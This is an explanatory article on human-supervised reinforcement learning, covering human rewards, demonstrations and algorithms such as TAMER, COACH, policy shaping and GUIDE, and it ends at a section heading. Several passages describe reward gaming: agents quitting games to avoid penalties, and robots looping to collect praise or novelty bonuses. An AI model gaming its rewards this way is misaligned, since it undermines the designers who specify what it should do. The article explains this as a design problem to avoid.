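# Human supervision during reinforcement learning: rewards and demonstrations given throughout training

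## What does it mean to supervise an agent while it learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The agent may be a robot, a game player or a language model. In the textbook version, a designer writes the rule that computes the rewards, and the agent then trains alone. In some other methods, a person called the supervisor watches the agent act throughout training and either scores its behaviour or shows it what to do.

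Researchers use several names for supervising an agent while it learns. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its title for human involvement at any stage, from an agent's design to its deployment. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) uses "interactive imitation learning" when a person corrects a robot's mistakes as they happen. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses "real-time human-guided RL" when an observer scores the agent as it acts. Strictly, an agent that learns from demonstrations alone is doing imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, because it has no reward to maximize. But reinforcement learning can also use demonstrations. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL, a system that trains by reinforcement learning on a mixture of the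 robot's own attempts, stored demonstrations and an operator's corrections.

### Eight drawers

Suppose a household robot is unloading a dishwasher and must learn which of eight drawers the user keeps the cups in. In this kitchen, it is drawer 6. The example simplifies one from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* by Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), who are interested in such chores because the right answer depends on the user.

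The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the list of drawers the robot has already tried with the cup in its gripper. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, here trying a particular drawer. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance. For example, an untrained robot might pick at random among the drawers it has not yet tried. After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*, here 1 when the cup lands in drawer 6 and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run through the task, and it ends when the cup is in its place.

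*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the full formal version, the Markov decision process, which also includes a probability for every possible next state and a distribution over starting states. In this process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the list of tried drawers. Without that list, no policy could avoid trying drawer 3 twice.

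A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted total over an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes to drawer 6 first has a return of 1. The return is 0.9 if it gets there on the second try and 0.48 if it gets there on the eighth. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

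Two further quantities describe single actions. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *value* of the state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent simply follows its policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. The table gives the numbers on the first try with a new cup for an untrained robot that picks at random and a trained robot that always goes to drawer 6.

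| First try with a new cup | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 0.71 | 1 |
| Q-value of drawer 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value of any other drawer | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Advantage of drawer 6 | +0.29 | 0 |
| Advantage of any other drawer | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The 0.71 is the average of eight equally likely returns, from 1 down to 0.48. The 0.67 is lower because a wrong first try uses up one step and leaves seven drawers to search.

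The reward for drawer 6 is 1 in both columns, but its advantage falls from 0.29 to zero as the robot improves, since a good action is no better than average once the policy always takes it. The cost of a mistake moves the other way: a wrong drawer is a small loss for a robot that was guessing anyway and a larger one for a robot that had the answer. (Woodward and colleagues measure advantage against the best possible policy, and on that definition it is never above zero.)

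This matters when a person supplies the numbers, because a supervisor's "good" could stand for more than one of these quantities. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues note in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that different methods treat the same human evaluation as a reward, as a target for supervised learning, or as something close to an advantage.

### Supervision before training and during it

The rule that gives a reward of 1 for drawer 6 requires somebody to write "drawer 6" into the program, but the robot's manufacturer doesn't know where this user keeps the cups.

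Traditionally, a person supplies the missing information in one of two ways, and finishes before the agent starts learning. They either write a reward function by hand or store a set of demonstrations, such as ten recordings of the user guiding the robot's arm to the right drawer. Behaviour cloning then fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, much as one would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. Baraka and colleagues observe that much research on learning from demonstrations still relies on demonstrations stored in advance, and they worry that enthusiasm for massive pre-collected datasets is displacing interactive methods.

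People who prefer to supervise throughout training have three main reasons.

One reason to supervise an agent while it learns is that rewards are hard to write down. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot, and they collect cases where a plausible one went wrong, such as agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. The same problem can arise in the drawer example. A designer who finds that the robot searches too timidly might add a bonus of 0.2 for every drawer it opens for the first time. Going straight to drawer 6 now has a return of 1.2, while opening all seven wrong drawers first and drawer 6 last has a return of 1.62, so the policy that maximizes return is to open every drawer for every cup. A supervisor in the kitchen would see this with the first few cups and could respond, whereas a designer who never watches the robot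 would have no occasion to find out.

The next reason is that people often provide rewards and demonstrations before training, "when the human is most uncertain about what information would help the agent", as Woodward and colleagues point out. The user who records ten demonstrations can't tell that the robot will confuse drawer 6 with drawer 7 because the two have the same handle. After watching it open drawer 7 twice, the user can see that a single label would clear up the confusion.

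Stored demonstrations have a related weakness, distribution shift, in which the learner meets states that its training data did not cover. Every recording shows the arm going straight to drawer 6. If the robot aims slightly wrong and opens drawer 5, it is in a state that appears in none of the recordings, and nothing in its training shows it what to do next. Welte and Rayyes present corrections during execution as a remedy, since people give them in the states that the robot's own errors lead to.

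The third reason is that failed attempts have real consequences outside a simulator. Trying eight drawers takes only a few minutes, but Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had in mind autonomous driving and financial investment, where an agent cannot be allowed many bad attempts. For robot arms, Lin and colleagues list sparse rewards, exploration that may be unsafe or unproductive, and the robot time that each failed attempt uses up. A person who steps in at the right moment can prevent much of this risk and lost time.

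Supervision can also take up a lot of the person's time. When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on five manipulation tasks with a single robot arm, the human intervention rate averaged 54%, ranging from 39% for removing and placing a ring to 77% for folding a towel. The trained policies succeeded in 84% of trials on average. That is respectable, but the person seems to have done much of the task during training. Much of the research on supervision during training is aimed at getting the same help from fewer or easier human actions.

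Supervision during training differs from supervision before it in that the person and the robot influence each other. Baraka and colleagues include this in their definition of the field: the person's actions change the robot's behaviour, and the robot's actions change what the person does next. A stored demonstration meets only the first half of that condition, because it stays the same whatever the robot does.

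### Which signal, and who decides when

Methods for supervision during training differ in what the person sends and in who chooses the moment.

The signal is usually a *human reward* or a *demonstration*. A human reward is a number, or just "good" or "bad", given in response to behaviour. A demonstration consists of actions that the supervisor chooses and the system records for the agent to learn from, and it can be as short as one labelled action. Baraka and colleagues distinguish four common teaching signals: demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Evaluation is the same as human reward. A correction responds to something the learner has just done, but it also indicates which action to take, so it can be grouped with demonstrations. Rankings fit less well into either category. Woodward and colleagues object that this whole body of work allows interaction only through rewards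 and demonstrations.

The supervisor may respond at every step, act when they see fit, or wait until the agent asks. A request from the agent for a reward or a demonstration is a *query*. *BEE* (2026), a paper on robot learning, says that human-in-the-loop methods differ mainly in when the human takes over and how the method reuses the resulting data.

Each combination has at least one method to its name:

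| Who decides the timing | Reward | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a signal at every step | GUIDE | DAgger |
| The supervisor | TAMER | HG-DAgger |
| The agent | Information Directed Reward Learning | ThriftyDAgger |

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) introduced GUIDE in the paper of the same name, and Knox and Stone introduced TAMER. The running example in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is a robot that asks a person to rate foods. The three methods in the right-hand column belong to one family and differ in what determines when the human steps in. *BEE* describes DAgger as relying on a human who is always available to label the states the agent visits. In HG-DAgger a human judges when to take control, and in ThriftyDAgger a risk budget triggers the handover.

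In the kitchen example, the top row describes a user who reacts to every drawer the robot reaches for. The middle row describes a user who watches and speaks up, or grabs the robot's arm, only when something is going wrong. The bottom row describes a user who can read in the next room until the robot calls.

The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Woodward and colleagues have only two headings for demonstrations during training, "continuously" and "at the agent's discretion", and they put HG-DAgger under the first, whereas the robotics papers of 2026 separate it from DAgger. Both choices are defensible, because the HG-DAgger supervisor acts only now and then but has to watch all the time to judge when to step in. Letting the supervisor choose when to act therefore reduces the number of actions but hardly reduces the attention required. Lin and colleagues likewise complain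 that current systems need a skilled operator to monitor the training continuously. Only the arrangement in the bottom row lets the supervisor leave, and its success then depends on whether the agent asks for help at the right times.

Kaufmann and colleagues consider the top row, where a person rewards every action, usually impractical because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Zhang and colleagues did get people to do it, by having them hover a mouse over a scale while the agent acted. But the sessions lasted only ten minutes, after which a model trained on the person's feedback took over.

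Software can also take over most of the supervisor's work in giving demonstrations. In the system that Lin and colleagues propose, a program learns when to switch from the robot's policy to one of two automatic helpers, while a person can still override the robot for safety. The human intervention rate fell to 0.77% and average success rose to 90%. However, much of the human contribution has moved to before training, because one helper steers the arm back towards a successful stored demonstration and the other runs a program written around the structure of the task. The results also come from one arm in one laboratory.

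### Where language models fit

The best-known use of human feedback fits the grid only loosely. ChatGPT, as Retzlaff and colleagues describe it, learns a reward model from human feedback and then optimizes its policy against that model. The feedback in such systems commonly consists of comparisons: a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues give the usual formula for turning choices into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model. If the two outputs have returns R₁ and R₂, then

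probability that the person prefers the first = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

and training adjusts the reward model until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For two recordings of the robot with returns of 1 and 0.9, the formula predicts that the user prefers the quicker one just 52% of the time. If users in fact prefer it nearly always, the fitted rewards will have to lie further apart than 1 and 0.9, so the scale of the learned rewards reflects how consistently people choose.

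A comparison is a judgement of behaviour, which puts it nearest to the reward column, but the agent's reward is the number that the reward model computes, not the person's answer. In the general algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues set out, the learning program generates the queries, as in the bottom row, but it doesn't wait for the answers, and the person need not be present while the agent acts. Comparisons can therefore go to people in batches between rounds of training, which is mostly how developers gather them. Researchers disagree on what to call this. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as interactive and online, because new answers keep refining the reward while the policy trains, whereas Zhang and colleagues class comparison methods as offline, because they cannot guide an agent in real time. In the example of the eight drawers, the robot would put cups away all week without correction,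 and on Sunday the user would go through fifty pairs of recordings and tick the better one in each.

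## How does an agent learn from rewards a person gives as it acts?

The simplest method is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and feed it the person's reward where it expects the environment reward, the number that the task itself computes. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate of the Q-value for every state and action and corrects it after each step. With a human reward h, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, write the correction as

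Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (h + γV(s′))

where s′ is the state the agent reaches next and V(s′) is the value it currently expects from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0, one "good" worth +1 for putting the cup in drawer 6 raises that Q-value to 0.5, and another raises it to 0.75.

Using a person's feedback as the reward assumes that the same behaviour always earns the same number, and that the agent should collect the largest discounted total it can. Ordinary praise doesn't fit these assumptions well. Suppose the user says "good" when the robot lifts a cup out of the dishwasher and again when the cup lands in drawer 6, and otherwise stays silent. If each praise counts as 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, putting the cup away has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Repeatedly lifting the cup and putting it back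 has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, if the user keeps praising each lift. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, report that such "positive reward cycles" are a common result of using human feedback as a reward. The user could break this one by giving −1 whenever the robot puts a cup back, which cuts the return of the loop to 0.53. But the user would then be looking for loopholes in a reward function, which supervision was supposed to make unnecessary.

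Some early systems worked this way anyway. Knox and Stone describe a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen that maximized the sum of human and environment reward, and a chat-room agent called Cobot that used people's reactions as its reward. MacGlashan and colleagues count Cobot as a partial success, but its developers struggled as people gave less feedback over time. In the formula above, silence is a reward of 0, so if the user gets bored of praising drawer 6, its Q-value falls even though nothing about the drawer has changed.

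### TAMER: predict the person's reward and look no further

Knox and Stone designed TAMER around the idea that a person watching the robot can already see where an action leads. A user who says "good" as the arm heads for drawer 6 has taken the rest of the episode into account, so the agent has no need to add up later rewards. It learns a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of the human reward that each action will get, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Each time step runs as follows:

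1. The agent collects any human reward h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h isn't zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for its previous action and adjusts the model to make that error smaller.
3. It observes the new state and predicts the human reward for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the original experiments on game-like tasks, the model could be a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and action. The adjustment to the weights w is then

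w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) x(s, a)

where x(s, a) is the list of features. Since different drawers share features, such as being close to the sink, a "bad" for one drawer also lowers the prediction for similar ones. This is supervised learning, and it amounts to reinforcement learning with γ set to 0.

Ignoring future rewards stops the robot from repeatedly lifting the cup and putting it back. Once the cup is in the gripper, the robot compares a predicted reward of 0 for putting it back with +1 for drawer 6, without counting the praise it could get for another lift. The model's predicted rewards don't need to be accurate, as long as they put the actions in the right order.

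Unlike Q-learning, TAMER also skips the update when the supervisor is silent (h is zero in step 2), because the supervisor may be looking elsewhere or may have left, satisfied with the result. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest predicted reward gave enough exploration in their tasks, because each "bad" lowers that action's prediction until another action's is higher. They concede that this fails if the supervisor doesn't know about some action or how good it is. If the supervisor praises a merely adequate action, the agent will keep choosing it indefinitely.

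*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports that its Tetris agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned roughly ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer. But the method depends on supervisors who judge each action by its long-term effects. If the user gives no reward until the cup is in drawer 6, TAMER never learns that lifting the cup was worth doing.

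### Which action was the reward for?

People need time to react. Knox and Stone observe that a supervisor can label individual actions if they are several seconds apart, but not if there are several per second. When actions come that quickly, the agent has to spread a late reward over earlier steps.

TAMER divides each reward among recent steps using a probability distribution over reaction times. Each step's share is the probability that the user's reaction began during that step. Suppose the user presses "good" at 5.0 s, reaction times are uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 s, and each step lasts 0.3 s. Whatever the user liked must have happened between 4.2 and 4.8 s. That period covers two steps, from 4.2 to 4.5 s and from 4.5 to 4.8 s, so each gets half of the reward. If the user presses at 5.1 s instead, the period runs from 4.3 to 4.9 s and overlaps three steps, which get 33%, 50% and 17%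 of the reward.

Knox and Stone's 2012 implementation labels each step with the total credit it receives, so pressing repeatedly produces a stronger reward. In the example, another press at 5.3 s would give the step from 4.5 to 4.8 s another 0.5 of credit, making its label 1.

How an agent learns from these rewards depends on the reaction time its designer assumes, and these assumptions vary a lot. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 s. Zhang and colleagues report that Deep TAMER, a 2018 successor to TAMER, spread each reward over the period 0.2 to 4 s before it. In their own system, GUIDE, they shifted all the human scores back by 2 s for a bowling game and by 1 s for two maze games. They chose those figures by trying the games themselves, so nobody knows how well the shifts suited the 50 people who took part.

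Faster signals would reduce the delay between an agent's action and a person's feedback. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to read approval or disapproval from brain activity. Seeing a mistake produces a characteristic wave in an electroencephalogram, with a negative peak after 80 to 300 ms, which is earlier than most button presses. However, a classifier has to detect this wave in the recording, and its errors add noise to the reward.

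Deep TAMER's main change was to replace the weighted sum of features with a deep neural network, so that the agent could learn from images of the screen. Its developers trained part of the network to compress game images before anyone gave feedback, and they stored past rewards so that the network could learn from each one repeatedly. With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent played Atari Bowling better than people did, at a time when ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with the game. But in 2024, Zhang and colleagues used a modified Bowling in which the agent chose only three numbers per roll, and their version of Deep TAMER, ordinary reinforcement learning and GUIDE all scored about the same.

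### Policy shaping: "right" as evidence

A person's "good" can also be treated as a label on an action, with no magnitude. Policy shaping, an approach from 2013, assumes that each state has one right action and that the person labels actions correctly with probability C. MacGlashan and colleagues say this kind of method treats feedback as probabilistic evidence about the policy.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the user has said "right" r times and "wrong" w times about drawer 6, and before any labels the two possibilities were equally likely. If drawer 6 is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the exponents swap. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

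probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Three "right"s and one "wrong" give the same result as two "right"s, because Δ is 2 in both cases. If a person labels at random, C is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 regardless of the labels. More praise makes the agent more confident that an action is right, whereas in Q-learning or TAMER a bigger reward raises the agent's estimate of how good the action is.

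The agent can easily combine the probabilities from the person's labels with those it has learned from the environment reward, by multiplying the two and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Suppose only drawers 6 and 7 are left. The robot's own experience gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the labels give 0.94 and 0.06. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, so the combined probability of drawer 6 is 0.87.

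The calculation requires a value for C and assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. Neither the value nor the assumption is reliable with a real supervisor. Someone who has forgotten that the cups moved last week will be wrong about drawer 6 every time, and by the tenth label the agent will be almost certain of the wrong drawer. Each label must also judge only the action, regardless of what the agent was doing before.

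### COACH: the reward as an advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) drops that last assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues built it for supervisors who judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, praising improvements and criticizing steps back. Their study of trainers supports this view of how people give rewards. Such feedback behaves like the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would typically do.

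The algorithm adjusts the policy directly, without storing Q-values or predicting human rewards. Let θ be the policy's parameters, π(s, a) the probability of action a in state s, and ρ the expected return. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s. No agent can compute this sum over every state and action, but it can estimate it from its own behaviour, because it meets state s about as often as d(s) says and chooses action a with probability π(s, a). Common actions turn up more often in the sample, so dividing by π(s, a) corrects for that. Each step then provides the estimate

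(∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)) × Q(s, a)

The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. For this reason, subtracting V(s) from all the Q-values in a state leaves the average estimate unchanged, and Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage. Many algorithms have a component called a critic that estimates the advantage. COACH uses the person's reward instead:

θ ← θ + α h ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

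Suppose a robot chooses between drawers 6 and 7, with π(6) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). For drawer 6, the fraction in the update is 1 − π(6). With α = 1, a single reward of +1 for choosing drawer 6 raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 91%. Any praise makes the action more likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged, so a supervisor can gradually stop praising a robot that has learned its task.

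The convergence in the algorithm's name is guaranteed only if the human reward equals the advantage on average, or the Q-value. The updates then follow the gradient to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that to give such rewards exactly, the person would have to "peer inside" the agent and see its policy. In practice, people estimate the policy by watching the agent. The theorem does not show how much a poor estimate harms learning.

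#### Five tricks for a small robot

To use COACH on a robot that makes a decision every 33 ms, MacGlashan and colleagues added a fixed delay of six steps, about 0.2 s, and an *eligibility trace*. The trace is a running total of the fractions in the update, and it shrinks by a factor λ at each step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α h e

The trace uses the state and action from six steps earlier. It lets one reward affect a stretch of behaviour, with less effect on older actions. For rewards of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the reward halves in under half a second. For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share takes almost four minutes to halve.

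The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. A trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to teach it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away when the ball came near. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes including the time to check the result. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. For one of the two that TAMER failed to learn, the trainer used a method from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and giving it a reward of +4. That reward had to reinforce the whole approach, and TAMER cannot reward such a long history of actions.

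TAMER could also lose behavior it had learned. In one test, the robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER learns from the error h − Ĥ(s, a), so even a positive reward lowers the prediction if it is smaller than predicted. For example, if the burst had raised the prediction for staying to 4 and the prediction for driving forward was 3, a single +1 could have lowered the prediction for staying to 2.5.

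That is a flaw for anyone whose praise varies in strength. But the trials are weak evidence about which of the two algorithms is better, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the training strategies that COACH was designed for.

### Three kinds of reward, three algorithms

A fairer comparison would vary the supervisor as well as the algorithm. Shah and colleagues did this in theory and in a small simulation, with three precisely defined ways of giving rewards:

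- *reward feedback*: the person gives the immediate reward of the task, such as 1 when the cup lands in drawer 6;
- *policy feedback*: the person gives 1 if the action is the one they would have taken and 0 if not;
- *advantage feedback*: the person gives the advantage of the action under the agent's current policy.

The original COACH ignores the discount factor, so it acts as if later rewards counted in full. In one example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 10, but COACH would still go left because it counts the rewards on the left as 14 in total.

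The E-COACH variant multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and doesn't decay the trace during the episode. It therefore suits more than one kind of supervisor. If the supervisor gives rewards, each action receives credit for all the discounted rewards that follow it, and their average is the action's Q-value. If the supervisor gives advantages, the later ones average zero because the agent's actions are on average exactly as good as its policy, so they add noise but no bias to the credit for earlier actions.

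The simulation used a 10-by-10 grid and 150 episodes, and Shah and colleagues averaged ten runs of each algorithm. The table combines the simulation results with their theoretical arguments.

| | Q-learning | TAMER | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward feedback | Proven; worked | Failed: ignores later rewards | Proven; worked |
| Policy feedback | Argued; worked | Works if it explores enough | Proven; worked |
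| Advantage feedback | No proof; worked | Had difficulty | Proven; worked |

"Proven" for E-COACH means that it is proven to reach a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. TAMER's trouble with advantage feedback is less certain than it appears in the table, since Shah and colleagues note that TAMER has succeeded with such feedback in other experiments.

Surprisingly, the simplest method does well throughout, but it still has the problem with the cup. The argument for policy feedback assumes the agent keeps acting forever and earns 1 for each right action, so a single wrong action always lowers the total. This doesn't hold for putting a cup away, because that task ends. If a user labels lifting the cup and choosing drawer 6 as right and putting the cup back as wrong, the rewards are the same 1, 1 and 0 as before, and the loop is again worth 5.26, against 1.9 for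 finishing the task. E-COACH maximizes the same total, so it has the same problem. Giving −1 for a wrong action would fix it in this kitchen, but none of the proofs includes that rule, and real people don't follow a formula anyway.

### When the task has a reward of its own

Many tasks provide an environment reward, but too rarely for an agent to learn from it quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) observes that TAMER agents usually learn faster than agents trained on the environment reward but level off at a lower performance. Combining the two approaches might give both faster learning and higher final performance. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tried eight ways to do this, all of which use the learned model Ĥ to influence an ordinary reinforcement learner.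 The 2012 paper retested the four that had worked. In each, a weight β sets how strongly Ĥ influences the learner.

| Technique | How it uses the model of human reward | Result on balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the environment reward | No significant change |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to the Q-value, for learning and for choosing | Better than either source alone |
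| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to the Q-value only when choosing an action | Better still |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual | Better still |

On the other task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, all four beat the agent that had only environment reward, and action biasing and control sharing again did best. Knox and Stone conclude that human advice should influence which action the agent takes but shouldn't alter what it learns about the action's value.

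An example with wrong advice shows why. Suppose the cups belong in drawer 6, which has a Q-value of 1, while drawer 7 has a Q-value of 0.9. A visitor has been praising drawer 7, so Ĥ is 1 for drawer 7 and 0 for drawer 6. With action biasing and β = 0.5, drawer 7 scores 1.4 and the robot tries it. The stored Q-value stays at 0.9, so the robot goes back to drawer 6 once β falls below 0.1. With reward shaping, the robot learns a Q-value of 1.4 for drawer 7. Reducing β doesn't change that stored value, so the robot keeps opening the wrong drawer until new experience lowers it.

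In its review of the theory, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that adding to the reward doesn't change the best policy if the addition is a discounted difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the *potential* Φ is a fixed number for each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1 when the cup is in the gripper and 0 when it is in the dishwasher. Lifting the cup then earns 0.9 and putting it back earns −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the loop earns nothing in total. People's praise rarely has this form, because they say "good" for the lift but don't subtract the reward when the agent puts the cup back. The guarantee also requires Φ to stay fixed, whereas human feedback shifts during training.

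In Knox and Stone's first experiments, the human training finished before the agent started learning from the environment reward. To let a person step in at any time, they made the model's influence vary. It grows for states and actions on which the person has recently given rewards and fades where there has been no training. If the person stays away long enough, the agent learns only from the environment reward. Action biasing and control sharing both worked here too. The evidence comes from two small control problems and one learning algorithm, with only a few trainers, including one of the authors.

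### Live scores from fifty people

GUIDE is a much larger test, and it uses the technique that did worst in Knox and Stone's comparison. At every step, Zhang and colleagues add the person's score to the environment reward:

reward = human score + environment reward

The 50 adults recruited had no training in the games or the algorithms. In one maze game the agent had to find a treasure, and in another it had to catch a hiding opponent. Both gave +10 for success and −1 for every step. The agent saw only the parts of the maze it had explored, so the environment reward alone gave it little help in finding its way.

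With the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 30% higher than that of the same learner without human scores, and 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. It reached the final level of the learner without human scores in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, GUIDE still did much better than both. After two minutes of feedback, the agents were exploring the mazes more efficiently, which suggests that people helped mainly by rewarding the search for something that the environment reward barely reflects.

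It is hard to tell whether this overturns Knox and Stone's advice, because Zhang and colleagues did not test action biasing or control sharing. They also used their own adaptation of Deep TAMER, since the original can't handle continuous actions such as steering. Adding up the rewards clearly can work when the environment reward is rare and the person scores every step, but it is still unknown whether this is the best use of those scores.

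*Pref-GUIDE* improves the phase after the person leaves, when GUIDE relies on a network that predicts their scores. The trouble with predicting scores is that people change their standards. If a user gives an action 0.8 in the first minute and 0.3 in the ninth, a network fitted to both will predict 0.55, which matches neither judgement. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore uses only comparisons between moments that lie close together:

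1. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie.
3. It fits a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula.

A supervisor may become stricter over ten minutes, but their standards hardly change within five seconds, so comparisons within that window stay valid. The supervisor only has to keep scoring and doesn't make the comparisons.

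The experiments reused the scores that the 50 people had given for GUIDE and trained the agents for a further 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the mazes. With scores from the top 15 people, the new reward models beat GUIDE's in all three games. With scores from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure game, possibly because correcting the timing of careless scores doesn't make them informative.

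In another version, all 50 reward models vote on which of two behaviours is better, and the share of votes becomes the label for training a new model. In all three games, agents trained this way beat both GUIDE's agents and those trained on a single person's preferences. In both maze games they also beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an approximate upper limit. Pooling everyone's scores to train one model worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes, where different people's scores for similar behaviour conflicted.

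The vote works because everyone in the study had the same goal in each task, whether finding the treasure, catching the opponent or knocking down the pins, so their disagreements were mostly noise. If fifty households kept their cups in different drawers, a vote would send every robot to the most popular drawer, even in homes that keep their cups elsewhere.

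## What do people mean by the rewards they give?

Q-learning suits a supervisor whose "good" is an amount to be added up, policy shaping suits one who means that the action was right, and COACH suits one who means that it was better than the agent's usual behaviour. To find out what people mean in practice, researchers have asked volunteers to train a learner and recorded what they reward.

### Rewards for the next action

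Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which the player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table and an oven, and one way of baking the cake takes 28 actions, from fetching the bowl to putting the tray in the oven. Sophie learns by Q-learning. The program gives her a reward of −0.04 for every step and −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven, and the player can send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. Players can also click on an object to show that the reward is about that object, but the learning algorithm uses only the number.

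Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, used the game to test the assumption that people reward only what the agent has already done. Of 18 players, 15 gave rewards to the empty bowl or the empty tray on the shelf. Both objects are empty and on the shelf when the game starts, so these players could hardly have been praising Sophie's work and were instead showing her what to pick up next. Thomaz (2006) adds in her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, that eight of the players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Several players confirmed in interviews that they had meant to guide her.

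A learning algorithm that treats rewards as feedback on past actions will credit such a hint to the wrong action. Suppose the dishwasher robot has just opened drawer 3 by mistake, and the user points at drawer 6 and says "good". With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3, a reward of +1 raises the Q-value of opening drawer 3 from 0 to 0.3, so the robot becomes more likely to open drawer 3 again.

The game's instructions may have encouraged this use of rewards. They forbade players to tell Sophie what to do, but described clicking an object as "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", which sounds like an invitation to point. The figure of 15 also includes anyone who rewarded an empty bowl or tray even once. Players gave fewer rewards about objects towards the end of training, and many said, correctly, that these rewards "did not seem to be working".

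In a second experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal also let players direct Sophie's attention to an object by right-clicking on it. The 11 players who had this option trained her with about 49% fewer trials, 55% fewer actions and 38% fewer failures than 17 players who could only give rewards. These differences are large, but they come from small groups and one simulated task. Right-clicks gave Sophie information she would otherwise have lacked, and they may also have made the rewards more accurate, since players no longer needed to use rewards for pointing. The design can't separate these two effects.

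### Circling for praise

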